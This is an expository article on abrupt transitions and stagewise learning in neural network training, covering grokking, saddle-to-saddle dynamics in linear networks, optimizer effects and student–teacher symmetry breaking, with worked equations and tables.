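# Phase transitions and stagewise development in neural network training

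## What it means for training to proceed in stages

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by running the network on examples, measuring the errors, changing every weight slightly to reduce the errors, and repeating this thousands or millions of times. The network often improves gradually, quickly at first and then more slowly. But researchers have also recorded many cases in which a network makes almost no progress for a long period and then improves a great deal in a short one, sometimes several times in the same run.

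A flat stretch of this kind is a plateau, and the quick change that ends it is an abrupt transition. A stage is the period between two transitions, in which the network relies on one characteristic way of doing its task. The post *stagewise development in neural networks* describes a small language model that first learns which word fragments tend to follow which, then learns common sequences of three and four fragments, and only after that develops the internal machinery for continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

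### Networks, loss and checkpoints

Write the network as f(x, θ), where x is an input and θ the list of all its weights. In the notation that Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, use, the training set has n examples, and the loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how far the network's output on example i falls from the right answer. Training reduces the average:

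L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓᵢ(θ)

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if the probability was one half, 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and 10.8 if the model spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens.

The gradient of the loss, ∇L, lists for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small distance the other way:

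θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · ∇L(θ(t))

Here η is the learning rate and each update is one step. In practice the program estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise. Behaviour can change suddenly even though every update is small. The network in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (2023) had no special mechanism for insight, only a gradual learning rule with noise and a penalty on some of its weights, yet it suddenly switched strategy on a task that elicits moments of insight in people.

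A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step. Almost everything we know about how a training run progresses comes from the loss, which the program can log at every step, and from tests on checkpoints, which it saves at far fewer steps.

Loss curves are usually smooth. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes the typical learning curve, in both animals and machines, as an exponential approach to a final value, x(t) = x∞ + (x₀ − x∞)·e^(−γt), where γ is the speed of learning. The curve can also plateau when the activity is complex, which the paper attributes to a hidden search for a new way of acting.

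Part of the smoothness of a loss curve comes from averaging. If a network learns a thousand separate things at different times during training, and each takes a thousandth off the loss, the loss falls in steps too small to see. With fewer things to learn, the steps become visible. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It had to turn 16 input bits into 16 output bits, each the parity (odd or even) of three of the inputs. The total loss alternated between long plateaus and sharp drops. Plotting the loss of each output bit separately showed that every drop came from the network learning the rule for a single bit.

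### Where a jump can appear

Graphs in papers on sudden learning have at least three different horizontal axes: training time, model size and amount of data. A graph over training time shows a single network, but in a graph over model size or amount of data, each point is a different network at the end of its own training. A jump in the second kind of graph therefore does not show that any network improved suddenly.

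The public argument about "emergent" abilities began with jumps in performance as model size increased. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Ganguli and colleagues found in 2022 that overall test loss falls smoothly and predictably as models and their training data grow, while performance on some individual tasks, such as three-digit addition, improves suddenly.

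The same task can produce jumps on all three axes. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 18,544 training runs on ten problems from computer science textbooks, including binary addition and breadth-first search of a graph. The loss stalled and then fell quickly when model size and data increased together, when only the data increased, and within single runs. With model size and data both growing, only six of the ten tasks showed a clear break, and one of the six (finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum) showed it only for lists longer than 16 numbers.

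*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) treats training time and model size as nearly interchangeable. It uses evenly spaced checkpoints from one run in place of separately trained models of different sizes, on the grounds that models with the same loss do about equally well on downstream tasks whatever their size. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the stronger conclusion that a model stays at chance on a difficult task until its loss crosses a critical value, which would mean that size matters only because larger models reach that value sooner.

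Whether and when a language model learns a task seems to depend on both its size and chance. Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models with publicly available checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights), with ten random initializations per size. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned to continue a repeated string. At smaller sizes, some learned to do it and others never did, although models of the same size normally end training with similar loss. Larger models learned the task earlier on average.

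The choice of vertical axis matters as much, because a jump may appear in the loss, in one behaviour or in the network's internal structure, and these need not change at the same time. Naidu and colleagues found that part of their addition networks' internal structure was in place while the loss was still flat. Simple readouts trained on the networks' internal activity could already recover the carry, the bit that passes from one column to the next. The networks relied on the carry, since erasing it from the activity reduced accuracy by 41 percentage points on 16-bit sums and 75 points on 64-bit sums, beyond the effect of erasing something random. Erasing another early feature, a copied input bit, made no difference on 16-bit sums.

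*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports that the word statistics of a model trained on Shakespeare shifted as its output changed from fragments to real words, and that this shift was not visible in the loss curve. The result comes from one model with 3.6 million parameters, so it shows little more than that such a shift can happen.

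Some transitions concern neither loss nor ability. Zhou and colleagues sort the literature into changes in the gradients, in the curvature of the loss, in the path of the weights, and in behaviour, so two papers that both report a phase transition may describe quite different events. In their own experiment, which concerns the path of the weights, they changed the weights of an image classifier by about one part in ten million, then trained the original and the altered copy identically. The two ended in separate valleys of the loss if the change was made before roughly step 2,500, but stayed close if it was made later.

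### Fast change and true phase transitions

Most abrupt transitions look like a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve such as

A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The curve passes its halfway point at t₀ and takes about 4.4/k steps to climb from 10% to 90%. A large k makes the climb steep, but the curve is still continuous and looks gradual on a fine enough time scale.

In physics, "phase transition" has a stricter meaning, which the appendix to *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) explains in terms that also apply to networks. When a system can settle in either of two states, the odds between them depend exponentially on Λ times the difference in their energies, where Λ is a number that grows with the size of the system. If no other states compete and the new state's energy is lower by d, the chance of finding the system in the new state is roughly 1/(1 + e^(−Λd)), which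 is the sigmoid again with Λ in place of k. As d rises from −0.01 to +0.01, that chance goes from 27% to 73% when Λ is 100, but from nearly 0% to nearly 100% when Λ is 10,000. The slope becomes a true step only in the limit of an infinite system.

Physicists call this switch between competing states a first-order transition. In a second-order transition, the new property grows from zero without a jump, but its curve has a sharp corner where the growth begins. A crossover may look just as quick in an experiment, but it stays smooth however large the system becomes.

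*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) notes that phase transitions cannot occur in finite systems, so by this definition no real network undergoes one. But one can check whether a change sharpens as the network grows. *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025) does this for a change driven by the strength of the input signal. The steepest slope keeps increasing with network size, which suggests a discontinuity in the limit of infinite size.

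Lavie and colleagues studied a single attention head, the component through which a transformer draws information from other positions in a text, trained to copy the previous token. With softmax attention, the standard kind, their theory predicts a first-order transition, and in trained networks the loss dropped sharply at about 300 training sequences. With a simplified linear attention, the theory predicts a second-order transition followed by a crossover. The loss falls at both, so the theory is needed to tell them apart.

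Such care is rare for good reasons. The strict theory describes a system in equilibrium while some outside quantity varies, and a network in training is far from equilibrium. Lavie and colleagues vary the amount of data and calculate which solution is most probable, not whether an optimizer will reach it. A strict test also needs a series of networks of growing size, which a study of one training run does not have. Lavie and colleagues point out that even an exact formula for how long a transition takes would not show that it is a phase transition, because a crossover would obey one too. Most authors therefore use "phase transition" as a metaphor, and Hong and Hong cite a review by Bahri and colleagues that makes this point. The metaphor is useful when one internal solution displaces another. "Abrupt transition" means only that the change took a short time compared with the training before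 it.

### How the time axis and the checkpoints shape the picture

Even that modest claim depends on how one plots time. The best-known example is grokking, in which a network suddenly succeeds on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer on half of all the possible equations for division modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps round at 97). It reached almost perfect accuracy on those equations before step 1,000. On the other half, it showed very little sign of success until step 100,000 and came close to perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000.

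Their plot has a logarithmic time axis, so each tenfold increase in time takes up the same width. The table compares that rise with two invented rises in a run of the same length.

| Change | Steps | Share of a linear axis | Share of a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking run of Power and colleagues | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 90% | 17% |
| Early change (invented) | 100 to 1,000 | 0.09% | 17% |
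| Late change (invented) | 900,000 to 910,000 | 1% | 0.08% |

On a logarithmic axis, the grokking run has a long plateau and then a late, steep climb. On a linear axis, the plateau takes up only the first tenth of the graph, and the climb can spread over the rest. The early change looks vertical on a linear axis and gradual on a logarithmic one. A linear axis is better for someone who has to react to a run as it happens, because the number of steps matters most to them. A logarithmic axis is better for comparing runs of very different lengths.

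If the optimizer started making larger updates, gradual learning would look like a jump when plotted against training steps. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) checks for this in a language model that abruptly gets better at syntax, by replacing the step count with the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point, and the length of the path they had travelled. The jump appeared with all three measures.

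Checkpoints cause a different trouble. Pythia's 154 checkpoints lie at the start, at the powers of two up to step 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Suppose that the probability a model gives to the right answer climbs evenly from 0 to 0.9 between steps 50,050 and 50,950. The checkpoint at 50,000 shows 0 and the one at 51,000 shows 0.9, exactly as they would if the change had happened in a single step. When Baherwani and colleagues report that probabilities jump from one checkpoint to the next, the finding is that the rise took less than about 1,000 steps. That is under 1% of the run, so it does count as abrupt, but the shape of the rise is unknown. Wider gaps would be much worse. A run that saved only at powers of two would have nothing between steps 65,536 and 131,072, and almost any improvement in between would look like a leap. (Scoring can create the same illusion,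 for instance when a test gives no credit for a nearly correct answer.)

### What to ask of an abrupt transition

Four questions help in comparing one case with another: what jumps, what builds up beforehand, what sets the timing, and whether it repeats.

Describing a jump requires naming the quantity that jumps and both axes of the plot. In grokking, accuracy on unseen equations jumps when plotted against training time, long after accuracy on the training equations has flattened.

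The build-up is usually the hardest stage to find because, by definition, it does not show up in the headline metric. The carry bits in the addition networks are one example. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports another in a small transformer, whose attention moved gradually towards the right pattern before the loss suddenly dropped. Finding a quantity that rises early is not enough to link it to the transition, since many things change during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends tracking the hidden quantities, building a simple model of how they evolve, and testing that model by intervention. Baherwani and colleagues intervened on Pythia by copying the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads from just after a transition into the checkpoint just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance.

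Timing can depend on small changes in the amount of training data. In one of Power and colleagues' tasks, networks learned to compose rearrangements of five objects. When a network saw about 25 to 30% of the data, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to success on unseen examples by 40 to 50%. Five such cuts would together make that time five to eight times as long. In *Exploring Grokking* (2024), a network that saw 30% of the equations modulo 97 fitted them after about 200 steps, began to succeed on the rest at around 6,000 and finished at 9,100. With 45% of the equations, performance on the seen and unseen ones improved more or less together, and with 15% the network never succeeded on the unseen ones.

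Testing whether a transition repeats requires several runs that differ only in their random starting weights, and many studies have the resources for only one. A single run shows that a transition can happen, but it is a poor guide to when, or whether, it will happen in another run. In the 16-bit parity task, networks with different starting weights learned the output bits at different times and in different orders.

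## Deep linear networks and saddle-to-saddle learning

For most networks, only experiments can show when a transition will come. A deep linear network is an exception, because its transitions follow a formula. Such a network multiplies its input by one matrix of weights after another and does nothing else. With two layers, its output is

ŷ = W₂W₁x

A single matrix W = W₂W₁ would compute the same function, so the extra layer doesn't expand what the network can express, but it does change how the network learns. Gradient descent adjusts W₁ and W₂ separately, and the effect of changing one depends on the size of the other. This dependence is enough to produce long plateaus and sudden drops in the loss.

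### One mode at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the learning equations for this network, trained on squared error with a small learning rate. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so learning depends on the data only through the correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits the matrix of these correlations into modes. Each mode links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its singular value s is its strength. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, use the same network to model how children acquire concepts. In their example of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one strong mode separates the animals from the plants, and weaker modes separate the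 canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

Suppose that the modes start out in separate directions of the hidden layer, so that they do not interfere with one another. Each mode then has one weight p in the first layer and one weight q in the second, and the network has fully learned the mode when the product pq equals s. Gradient descent gives

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)  and  τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

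where t counts passes through the training data and τ is one divided by the learning rate. The speed of each weight is proportional to the other weight. When both are near zero, both barely move, however large the remaining error is.

The point p = q = 0 is a saddle point: the gradient is zero there, but the loss still falls in some directions. Close to it, s − pq is almost equal to s, so the sum p + q grows exponentially at the rate s/τ while the difference p − q shrinks at the same rate. The two weights soon become nearly equal. Setting p = q turns the pair of equations into a single one for the learned strength a = pq:

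τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Learning is slow when a is near 0 and slow again when a is near s. Starting from a small value a₀, the solution is a sigmoid:

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) · e^(−2st/τ))

It reaches half its final height at

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

Strong modes therefore come first, and the starting value matters only through its logarithm.

If two modes have strengths 3 and 1 and both start at a₀ = 0.001, the stronger reaches half its final value at (τ/6) · ln 2999, or about 1.33τ, and the weaker at (τ/2) · ln 999, or about 3.45τ. With a learning rate of 0.001, these times are about 1,330 and 3,450 passes through the data. The loss is the sum of ½(s − a)² over the two modes.

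| Time | Learned strength, mode with s = 3 | Learned strength, mode with s = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 0.5τ | 0.020 | 0.003 | 4.94 |
| 1τ | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
| 1.5τ | 2.19 | 0.020 | 0.81 |
| 2τ | 2.95 | 0.052 | 0.45 |
| 3τ | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4τ | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5τ | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

In the first 0.5τ, the strong mode grows twentyfold while the loss falls by about 1%. This is the simplest form of the hidden build-up, in which something grows exponentially while it is still too small to affect the output much. The loss then drops quickly until just below 0.5, where its fall slows sharply. A network that has learned only the strong mode has a loss of 0.5.

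That plateau is short because the weak mode takes 2.2τ to climb from 10% to 90% of its height, about as long as the gap between the two half-height times. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus without slowing the climbs. With a₀ = 0.000001, the half-height times become 2.49τ and 6.91τ, and the loss stays between 0.48 and 0.50 from 3.5τ to 5τ.

A network with a single weight matrix has no plateaus. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2018 that each of its modes, when it starts from zero, grows as s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where s is its final strength. Every mode, strong or weak, therefore reaches half its final strength at 0.69τ.

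Real networks do not start with their modes separated. In the 2013 simulations of Saxe and colleagues, linear networks with small random initial weights still followed the formula closely, with some delay because the modes compete at first. Networks with a tanh activation (an S-shaped function applied to each hidden unit) also followed it closely, although the researchers warned that this probably depends on the task.

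Their analysis also covers more layers. With D weight matrices instead of two, the equation becomes

τ da/dt = D · a^(2 − 2/D) · (s − a)

For D = 3, the weak mode in the example would need about 9.1τ to reach half height instead of 3.45τ. The growth starts more slowly and then accelerates more sharply. But when Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of 3 to 100 layers on images of handwritten digits and tuned the learning rate for each depth, the training time levelled off as depth increased.

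### From one saddle to the next

In the example with two modes, the gradient vanishes when the network has learned neither mode, only the strong one, only the weak one, or both. The losses at these points are 5, 0.5, 4.5 and 0, and all but the last are saddles. The run starts near the saddle with loss 5, passes near the one with loss 0.5, and ends at loss 0. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

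Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended the idea far beyond linear networks. They treat a layer as a sum of interchangeable units, each with incoming weights uᵢ and outgoing weights vᵢ. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides over an image) or an attention head. Effective units are those the network is using, which can be far fewer than the units it has.

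Their argument starts with a narrow network that has settled at a point where its gradient is zero. Adding a unit whose weights are all zero changes neither the network's output nor the gradients of the old units. The new unit's outgoing weights get no gradient because the unit outputs nothing, and its incoming weights get none because its outgoing weights are zero. So the wider network is also at a point of zero gradient.

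One can also embed a narrow network in a wider one by copying a unit and splitting its outgoing weights between the original and the copy. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, the copy's incoming weights can also be a positive multiple of the original's. In a linear network, the new unit can be any linear combination of the existing ones. Zhang and colleagues call all these points embedded fixed points. A network with one unit usually cannot fit the data exactly, so its best solution still has some loss. When embedded in a wider network that can reach a lower loss, this solution is a saddle under mild conditions.

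These saddles are connected by invariant manifolds, which are sets of weight settings that training never leaves once it is exactly inside. Each manifold is defined by a relation between weights that training preserves. For example, two units with exactly equal weights receive equal gradients at every step, so they stay equal. Similarly, a unit with zero weights stays at zero, two ReLU units with proportional weights stay proportional, and linear units whose weights are linear combinations of one another remain so. On these manifolds, some units are redundant, so a wide network behaves like a narrower one.

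When a small perturbation breaks exactly one of these relations at a saddle with h effective units, the weights move along the manifold for h + 1 effective units until they reach a point of zero gradient, usually the next saddle. During this step, the loss plateaus while the weights leave the old saddle, then drops quickly as they approach the new one.

This shows only that such paths exist. A random nudge would normally break many relations at once, and the network could then leave the saddle with all its units growing together. Training follows the narrow paths only if one part of the network grows much faster than the rest.

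### Data separate directions, starting weights separate units

In a linear network with weights near zero, every unit's weights grow along mode k at a rate s_k, the strength of that mode in the data, so the strongest mode grows fastest in every unit. If the weights start at about 0.001, then by the time the strongest component has grown to about 1, the next one has reached roughly 0.001^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest strengths. For strengths 3 and 1 that is 0.01, so the units all point in almost the same direction and the network behaves as if it had one unit. For strengths 3 and 2.7 it is 0.5, and the two modes emerge almost together.

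In quadratic networks, a unit's output depends on the square of its incoming weights, or on the product of two sets of them. Linear attention, which is attention without the softmax step, belongs to this class because its key and query weights multiply each other. Zhang and colleagues illustrate how units grow in these networks with the simplest such equation, dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If one unit starts at 0.0010 and another at 0.0009, the first reaches 1 at t = 999, when the second is still below 0.01. Under ordinary exponential growth, the second would still be at 90% of the first. A small lead in the random starting weights therefore becomes a large one, and units become active one at a time.

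The two mechanisms produce different weight structures. A linear network on a plateau spreads its solution over all its units, which share one or a few directions. A quadratic network concentrates its solution in a few large units and leaves the rest near zero, so the network is easier to prune.

They also lead to different predictions about plateau length. Zhang and colleagues tested these predictions on linear networks and linear attention, using data with three modes whose strengths fell off as a power law.

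| | Linear fully connected network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| What grows at different speeds | Directions shared by all units | Individual heads |
| Source of the difference | Strengths of the modes in the data | Random starting weights |
| Effect of adding units | Almost none | Shorter plateaus |
| Effect of making all the strengths equal | Only the first plateau remains | Plateaus shrink but remain |

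Extra heads help because, with more random draws, the largest starting values lie closer together, so the leading head has less of an advantage. In a linear network, extra units change little because all the units grow along the same directions at the same speeds. When the strengths are equal, a linear network leaves the saddle at zero and learns everything at once.

The last prediction concerned the starting weights. Larger random weights gradually shortened the plateaus, and at intermediate sizes the network still learned roughly from simple to complex while its plateaus faded. Plateaus also appeared when Zhang and colleagues started a linear network far from any saddle but near an invariant manifold, using large low-rank weights plus a small perturbation. The loss fell at once and only later showed plateaus and sigmoid drops. When the starting rank was exactly what the task needed, the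 loss dropped exponentially with no plateaus. The absence of a plateau is therefore weak evidence about how a network has learned.

In a test on pairs of handwritten digits, linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units and extremely small starting weights both showed two drops in the loss. Each drop coincided with the growth of one more singular value of the first weight matrix. The plateau between the drops was longer when the digits were harder to tell apart. For the linear network, the strength that governs this plateau was 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but only 1.38 for 3 and 5, and the strengths were roughly consistent with the plateau durations.

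### Large weights, tanh units and depth

Saddle-to-saddle learning requires the weights to start near an invariant manifold and to stay close to one as they escape a saddle. Large random initial weights are almost never near such a manifold, so the plateaus in the loss disappear.

Tanh networks violate the second condition. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so the weights first align as they do in a linear network. But tanh flattens for larger inputs, and two units with proportional weights do not stay proportional. Zhang and colleagues cannot predict what happens after the first drop, and they think tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. In the 2013 simulations, tanh networks tracked the linear curves over several modes, but this does not contradict their view because the simulations covered only one task with 32 uncorrelated inputs. A network whose first layer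 uses x · tanh(x) instead, which behaves like x² near zero, did show the full sequence.

Some networks also have no intermediate saddle. A linear network with a single output can represent any solution with one unit, so training needs no second stage after the weights leave zero.

Proofs cover fewer cases than simulations. According to Zhang and colleagues, a proof for the whole training path exists only for diagonal linear networks, in the limit of small starting weights. In a diagonal linear network, each input has its own chain of weights, and its coefficient in the output is their product, like pq above. The network learns one or a few coefficients at a time. For fully connected linear networks, proofs exist when the inputs are uncorrelated and the modes start out separated. Without those assumptions, researchers understand the path to the first saddle well but not the path to later ones.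 They don't yet know which of the many saddles with the same number of effective units comes next. Zhang and colleagues call their own account of how training stays near the manifolds heuristic.

Deep networks also have the embedded fixed points and invariant manifolds, but the analysis of growth rates covers only two-layer networks. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that each layer of a deep network follows the same rule, so directions separate if the layer's units are linear in their own weights, and individual units separate if the units are quadratic in them. Their simulations of six small deep networks agree with this. They also trained four-layer networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers. The skipped layers could stay near zero, so the networks behaved like shallower ones and learned faster, though still in steps.

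*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) analyses the first step, the escape from the saddle at zero, in ReLU networks of any depth. Multiplying every weight by a small factor c multiplies the output of an L-layer ReLU network by c^L. As a result, near zero the weight vector first turns towards an escape direction while its norm barely changes, then grows along that direction until the loss drops. The paper proves that in the fastest escape direction, the deeper layers are nearly rank one, so each passes on little besides a single combination of its inputs. The ratio of a layer's largest singular value to the next grows at least as the fourth root of the layer's depth, up to a constant factor, so this lower bound doubles for a layer 16 times deeper.

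This differs from linear networks, in which every layer has rank one at the first escape. Bantzis and colleagues give a small dataset for which the first ReLU layer must have rank two. Their theorem describes the fastest escape direction, but a particular run may settle into a slower one. They conjecture that the bottleneck rank, the smallest number of dimensions through which the network's function can pass, rises step by step over the later saddles.

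### An optimizer that skips the saddles

All these results assume gradient descent, in which weights move slowly wherever the gradient is small. Muon, an optimizer that developers have recently adopted for language models including DeepSeek-V4, instead sets all the non-zero singular values of the matrix of proposed changes to a layer to approximately one. The update is then about equally large in every direction in which the gradient has even a weak component.

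Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, argue that Muon is fast because saddles do not slow it down. Their theory covers Spectral GD, a simplified version of Muon that has no momentum and computes the singular values exactly. In a two-layer linear network, Spectral GD makes the weights p and q of every mode grow at the same constant speed. Their product grows as the square of time, so a mode of strength s is fully learned after a time proportional to √s.

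In the two-mode example, if time is measured so that each weight grows by 1 per unit, the weak mode finishes at time 1 and the strong one at 1.73. The loss falls from 5 to 2 and then to 0 with no plateau in between. Gradient descent would have finished the strong mode first. Dragutinović and colleagues found the same contrast in linear attention, where gradient descent learned the heads one by one and Spectral GD learned them all together.

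The faster training can lead to worse generalization. In one experiment, small networks were trained to translate between seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, using only 14 of the 49 pairings. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random batches) learned the rule behind all the pairings and solved those it had never seen. The network trained with Spectral GD fitted the 14 perfectly but failed on most of the others. Its hidden layer used many more dimensions than the four the task needs. A two-layer transformer trained with Muon itself also failed to extrapolate to related but unseen data, while its counterpart trained with stochastic gradient descent succeeded.

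However, slow, ordered learning is not always better. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained an image classifier on handwritten digits to which they had added one pixel whose position revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent relied on the digit for longer and did better than Muon on images without the pixel. Once the pixel was bright enough, Muon did better, because gradient descent learned the pixel first.

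## Student–teacher networks and symmetry breaking

In the linear networks of the previous section, training stalls because some weights are still too small to matter. A network can also stall when its hidden units have grown to a useful size but all do the same job. Researchers study this with a student–teacher model, in which a student network trains on random inputs labeled by a teacher network with fixed weights. Because the teacher's weights are known, researchers can measure exactly what the student has learned at each moment. Saad and Solla solved the classic case, a two-layer network, in the mid-1990s in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*.

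### A few overlaps in place of thousands of weights

The student has K hidden units and the teacher has M. Each input ξ is a list of N independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Student unit i has a weight vector Jᵢ and teacher unit n has a weight vector Bₙ. The outputs are

student: Σ g(Jᵢ·ξ)  and  teacher: Σ g(Bₙ·ξ)

where g is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. Only the Jᵢ change during training. The loss on one example is half the squared difference between the two outputs, and the generalization error is the average of that loss over all possible inputs. The student sees each example once and then gets a new one, a scheme called on-line learning.

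The order parameters of this model are the overlaps

Qᵢₖ = Jᵢ·Jₖ  and  Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ·Bₙ

Q measures the lengths of the student's weight vectors and how similar they are to one another. R measures how far each student weight vector extends along each teacher weight vector.

The loss on an example depends on the input only through the sums xᵢ = Jᵢ·ξ and yₙ = Bₙ·ξ. Each sum adds up a great many small random terms, so when N is large the sums jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The overlaps fix that distribution completely, and therefore any average over inputs as well. A single example also moves each overlap by only about 1/N, so the randomness of individual examples averages out. If α is the number of examples divided by N, the overlaps obey

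dRᵢₙ/dα = η⟨δᵢyₙ⟩  and  dQᵢₖ/dα = η⟨δᵢxₖ + δₖxᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢδₖ⟩

Here η is the learning rate, δᵢ is the error signal that reaches unit i, and the angle brackets denote an average over inputs. The right-hand sides contain only overlaps, so the equations are closed. A student with two hidden units and 1,000 inputs has 2,000 weights, but seven overlaps are enough to describe its learning. Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, calculate the averages explicitly and note that the method becomes exact as N grows.

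### Two units that start out the same

Take K = M = 2, with teacher vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. When the learning rate is small, both student units first move to the same place:

J₁ = J₂ = 0.41 · (B₁ + B₂)

At the symmetric plateau, a saddle of the kind described in the previous section, each student unit has learned the same average of the two teacher units. The generalization error is 0.0116, compared with 0.333 for a student with all weights at zero, so the student has removed more than 96% of the error before its units learn to imitate different teacher units.

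Random starting weights make the two units differ slightly. Suppose that unit 1 overlaps with B₁ by 0.41 + r and with B₂ by 0.41 − r, and that unit 2 has the opposite preference. Saad and Solla's analysis near the plateau gives, for K = 2,

r(α) = r₀ · e^(ηα/15.2)

The difference grows exponentially, but to first order it doesn't change the error. According to their error formula, the error falls by only about 0.13r². The table shows a run with η = 0.1, starting when r = 0.001.

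| Examples seen, divided by N | r | Fall in error below the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001% |
| 350 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 520 | 0.03 | 1% |
| 700 | 0.1 | 11% |

During the first 350 units of time, r grows tenfold and the error barely changes. Soon after the last time shown in the table, each student unit aligns with one teacher unit, its overlap with the other falls to zero, and the error decays exponentially towards zero. Physicists call this symmetry breaking because the two student units were interchangeable and now have different roles. Which student unit aligns with which teacher unit depends on the starting weights. A student with fewer units than its teacher goes through similar stages but ends with some error left.

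### What sets the length of the plateau

As in linear networks, the length of the plateau depends on the initial overlap only through its logarithm. Independent random vectors in N dimensions overlap by about 1/√N, so the plateau length grows like ½ ln N and roughly doubles when N goes from 1,000 to a million. Saad and Solla started their simulations with overlaps below 10⁻¹², far smaller than random initialization would give at any realistic N, which made the plateaus long and easy to see.

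Raising the learning rate shortens the plateau proportionally, but above roughly 5.4/K the student can no longer reach the perfect solution. The time constant (15.2 in the example above) grows with the number of units and is about 2πK when K = M is large. If that formula still held near the maximum learning rate, the shortest possible plateau would grow roughly as K².

*Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) reports that when the student has more units than the teacher, the height of the plateau stays the same but its length grows in proportion to K. After the transition, several student units share one teacher unit. In the linear attention networks of the previous section, extra heads shortened the plateau, so there is no general rule about whether a wider network escapes sooner.

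The escape from the plateau is not a phase transition in the strict sense. The equations become exact as N goes to infinity, but their solutions are smooth curves, and the drop in error takes a time of order 15.2/η however large N is. The plateau lengthens logarithmically with N, so the drop takes up a slowly shrinking share of the run.

### When the best solution itself changes

On-line learning uses fresh examples at every step, so the number of examples measures only training time. The specialized student is the best solution throughout training. With a fixed training set, however, the amount of data can change which solution is best.

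*Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* studies this for the same kind of network, using methods from equilibrium physics rather than following gradient descent. It assigns every setting of the weights a probability that falls exponentially with its training error, then calculates which kind of setting dominates. Solutions in which the units are alike fit the data worse but are much more numerous, so they dominate when there are few examples. With more examples, the specialized solutions dominate because they fit better. For K = 2, specialization grows continuously from zero at a critical number of examples, a second-order transition. For K ≥ 3, the transition is first-order, and the student jumps from poor to good generalization.

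The follow-up paper *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* considers very many hidden units and a student that fits its training data as well as possible. The student then jumps to perfect generalization when the number of examples equals the number of weights. The transition can also be continuous in large networks, as *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) derives for a related model. The model's learning curves for 10 and for a million hidden units coincide beyond the critical point.

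These are phase transitions in the strict sense, but the equilibrium calculation does not predict how long training would take to reach the better solution.

### Attention by position or by meaning

*A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) analyses a single attention layer that reads sentences of two tokens, each a random vector of d numbers. The teacher mixes the two tokens using a weighted sum of two rules. One rule depends on the tokens' content (semantic attention), and the other is a fixed table that depends only on their positions. A parameter ω sets the share of the positional rule.

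The student has a single weight vector for matching tokens. Its two order parameters are its overlap θ with the teacher's semantic weights and its overlap m with the vector that marks position. Cui and colleagues found two relevant minima of the training loss. At one, θ is zero and m is positive, so the student attends partly by position. At the other, m is zero and θ is positive, so it attends by content.

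Both minima exist on both sides of the transition. Let α now be the number of training sentences divided by d. The positional minimum has the lower training loss when α is below a critical value α_c, and the semantic minimum does when α is above it, so the best solution switches abruptly from one mechanism to the other at α_c. The critical value rises with ω, because a weaker semantic signal takes more data to detect.

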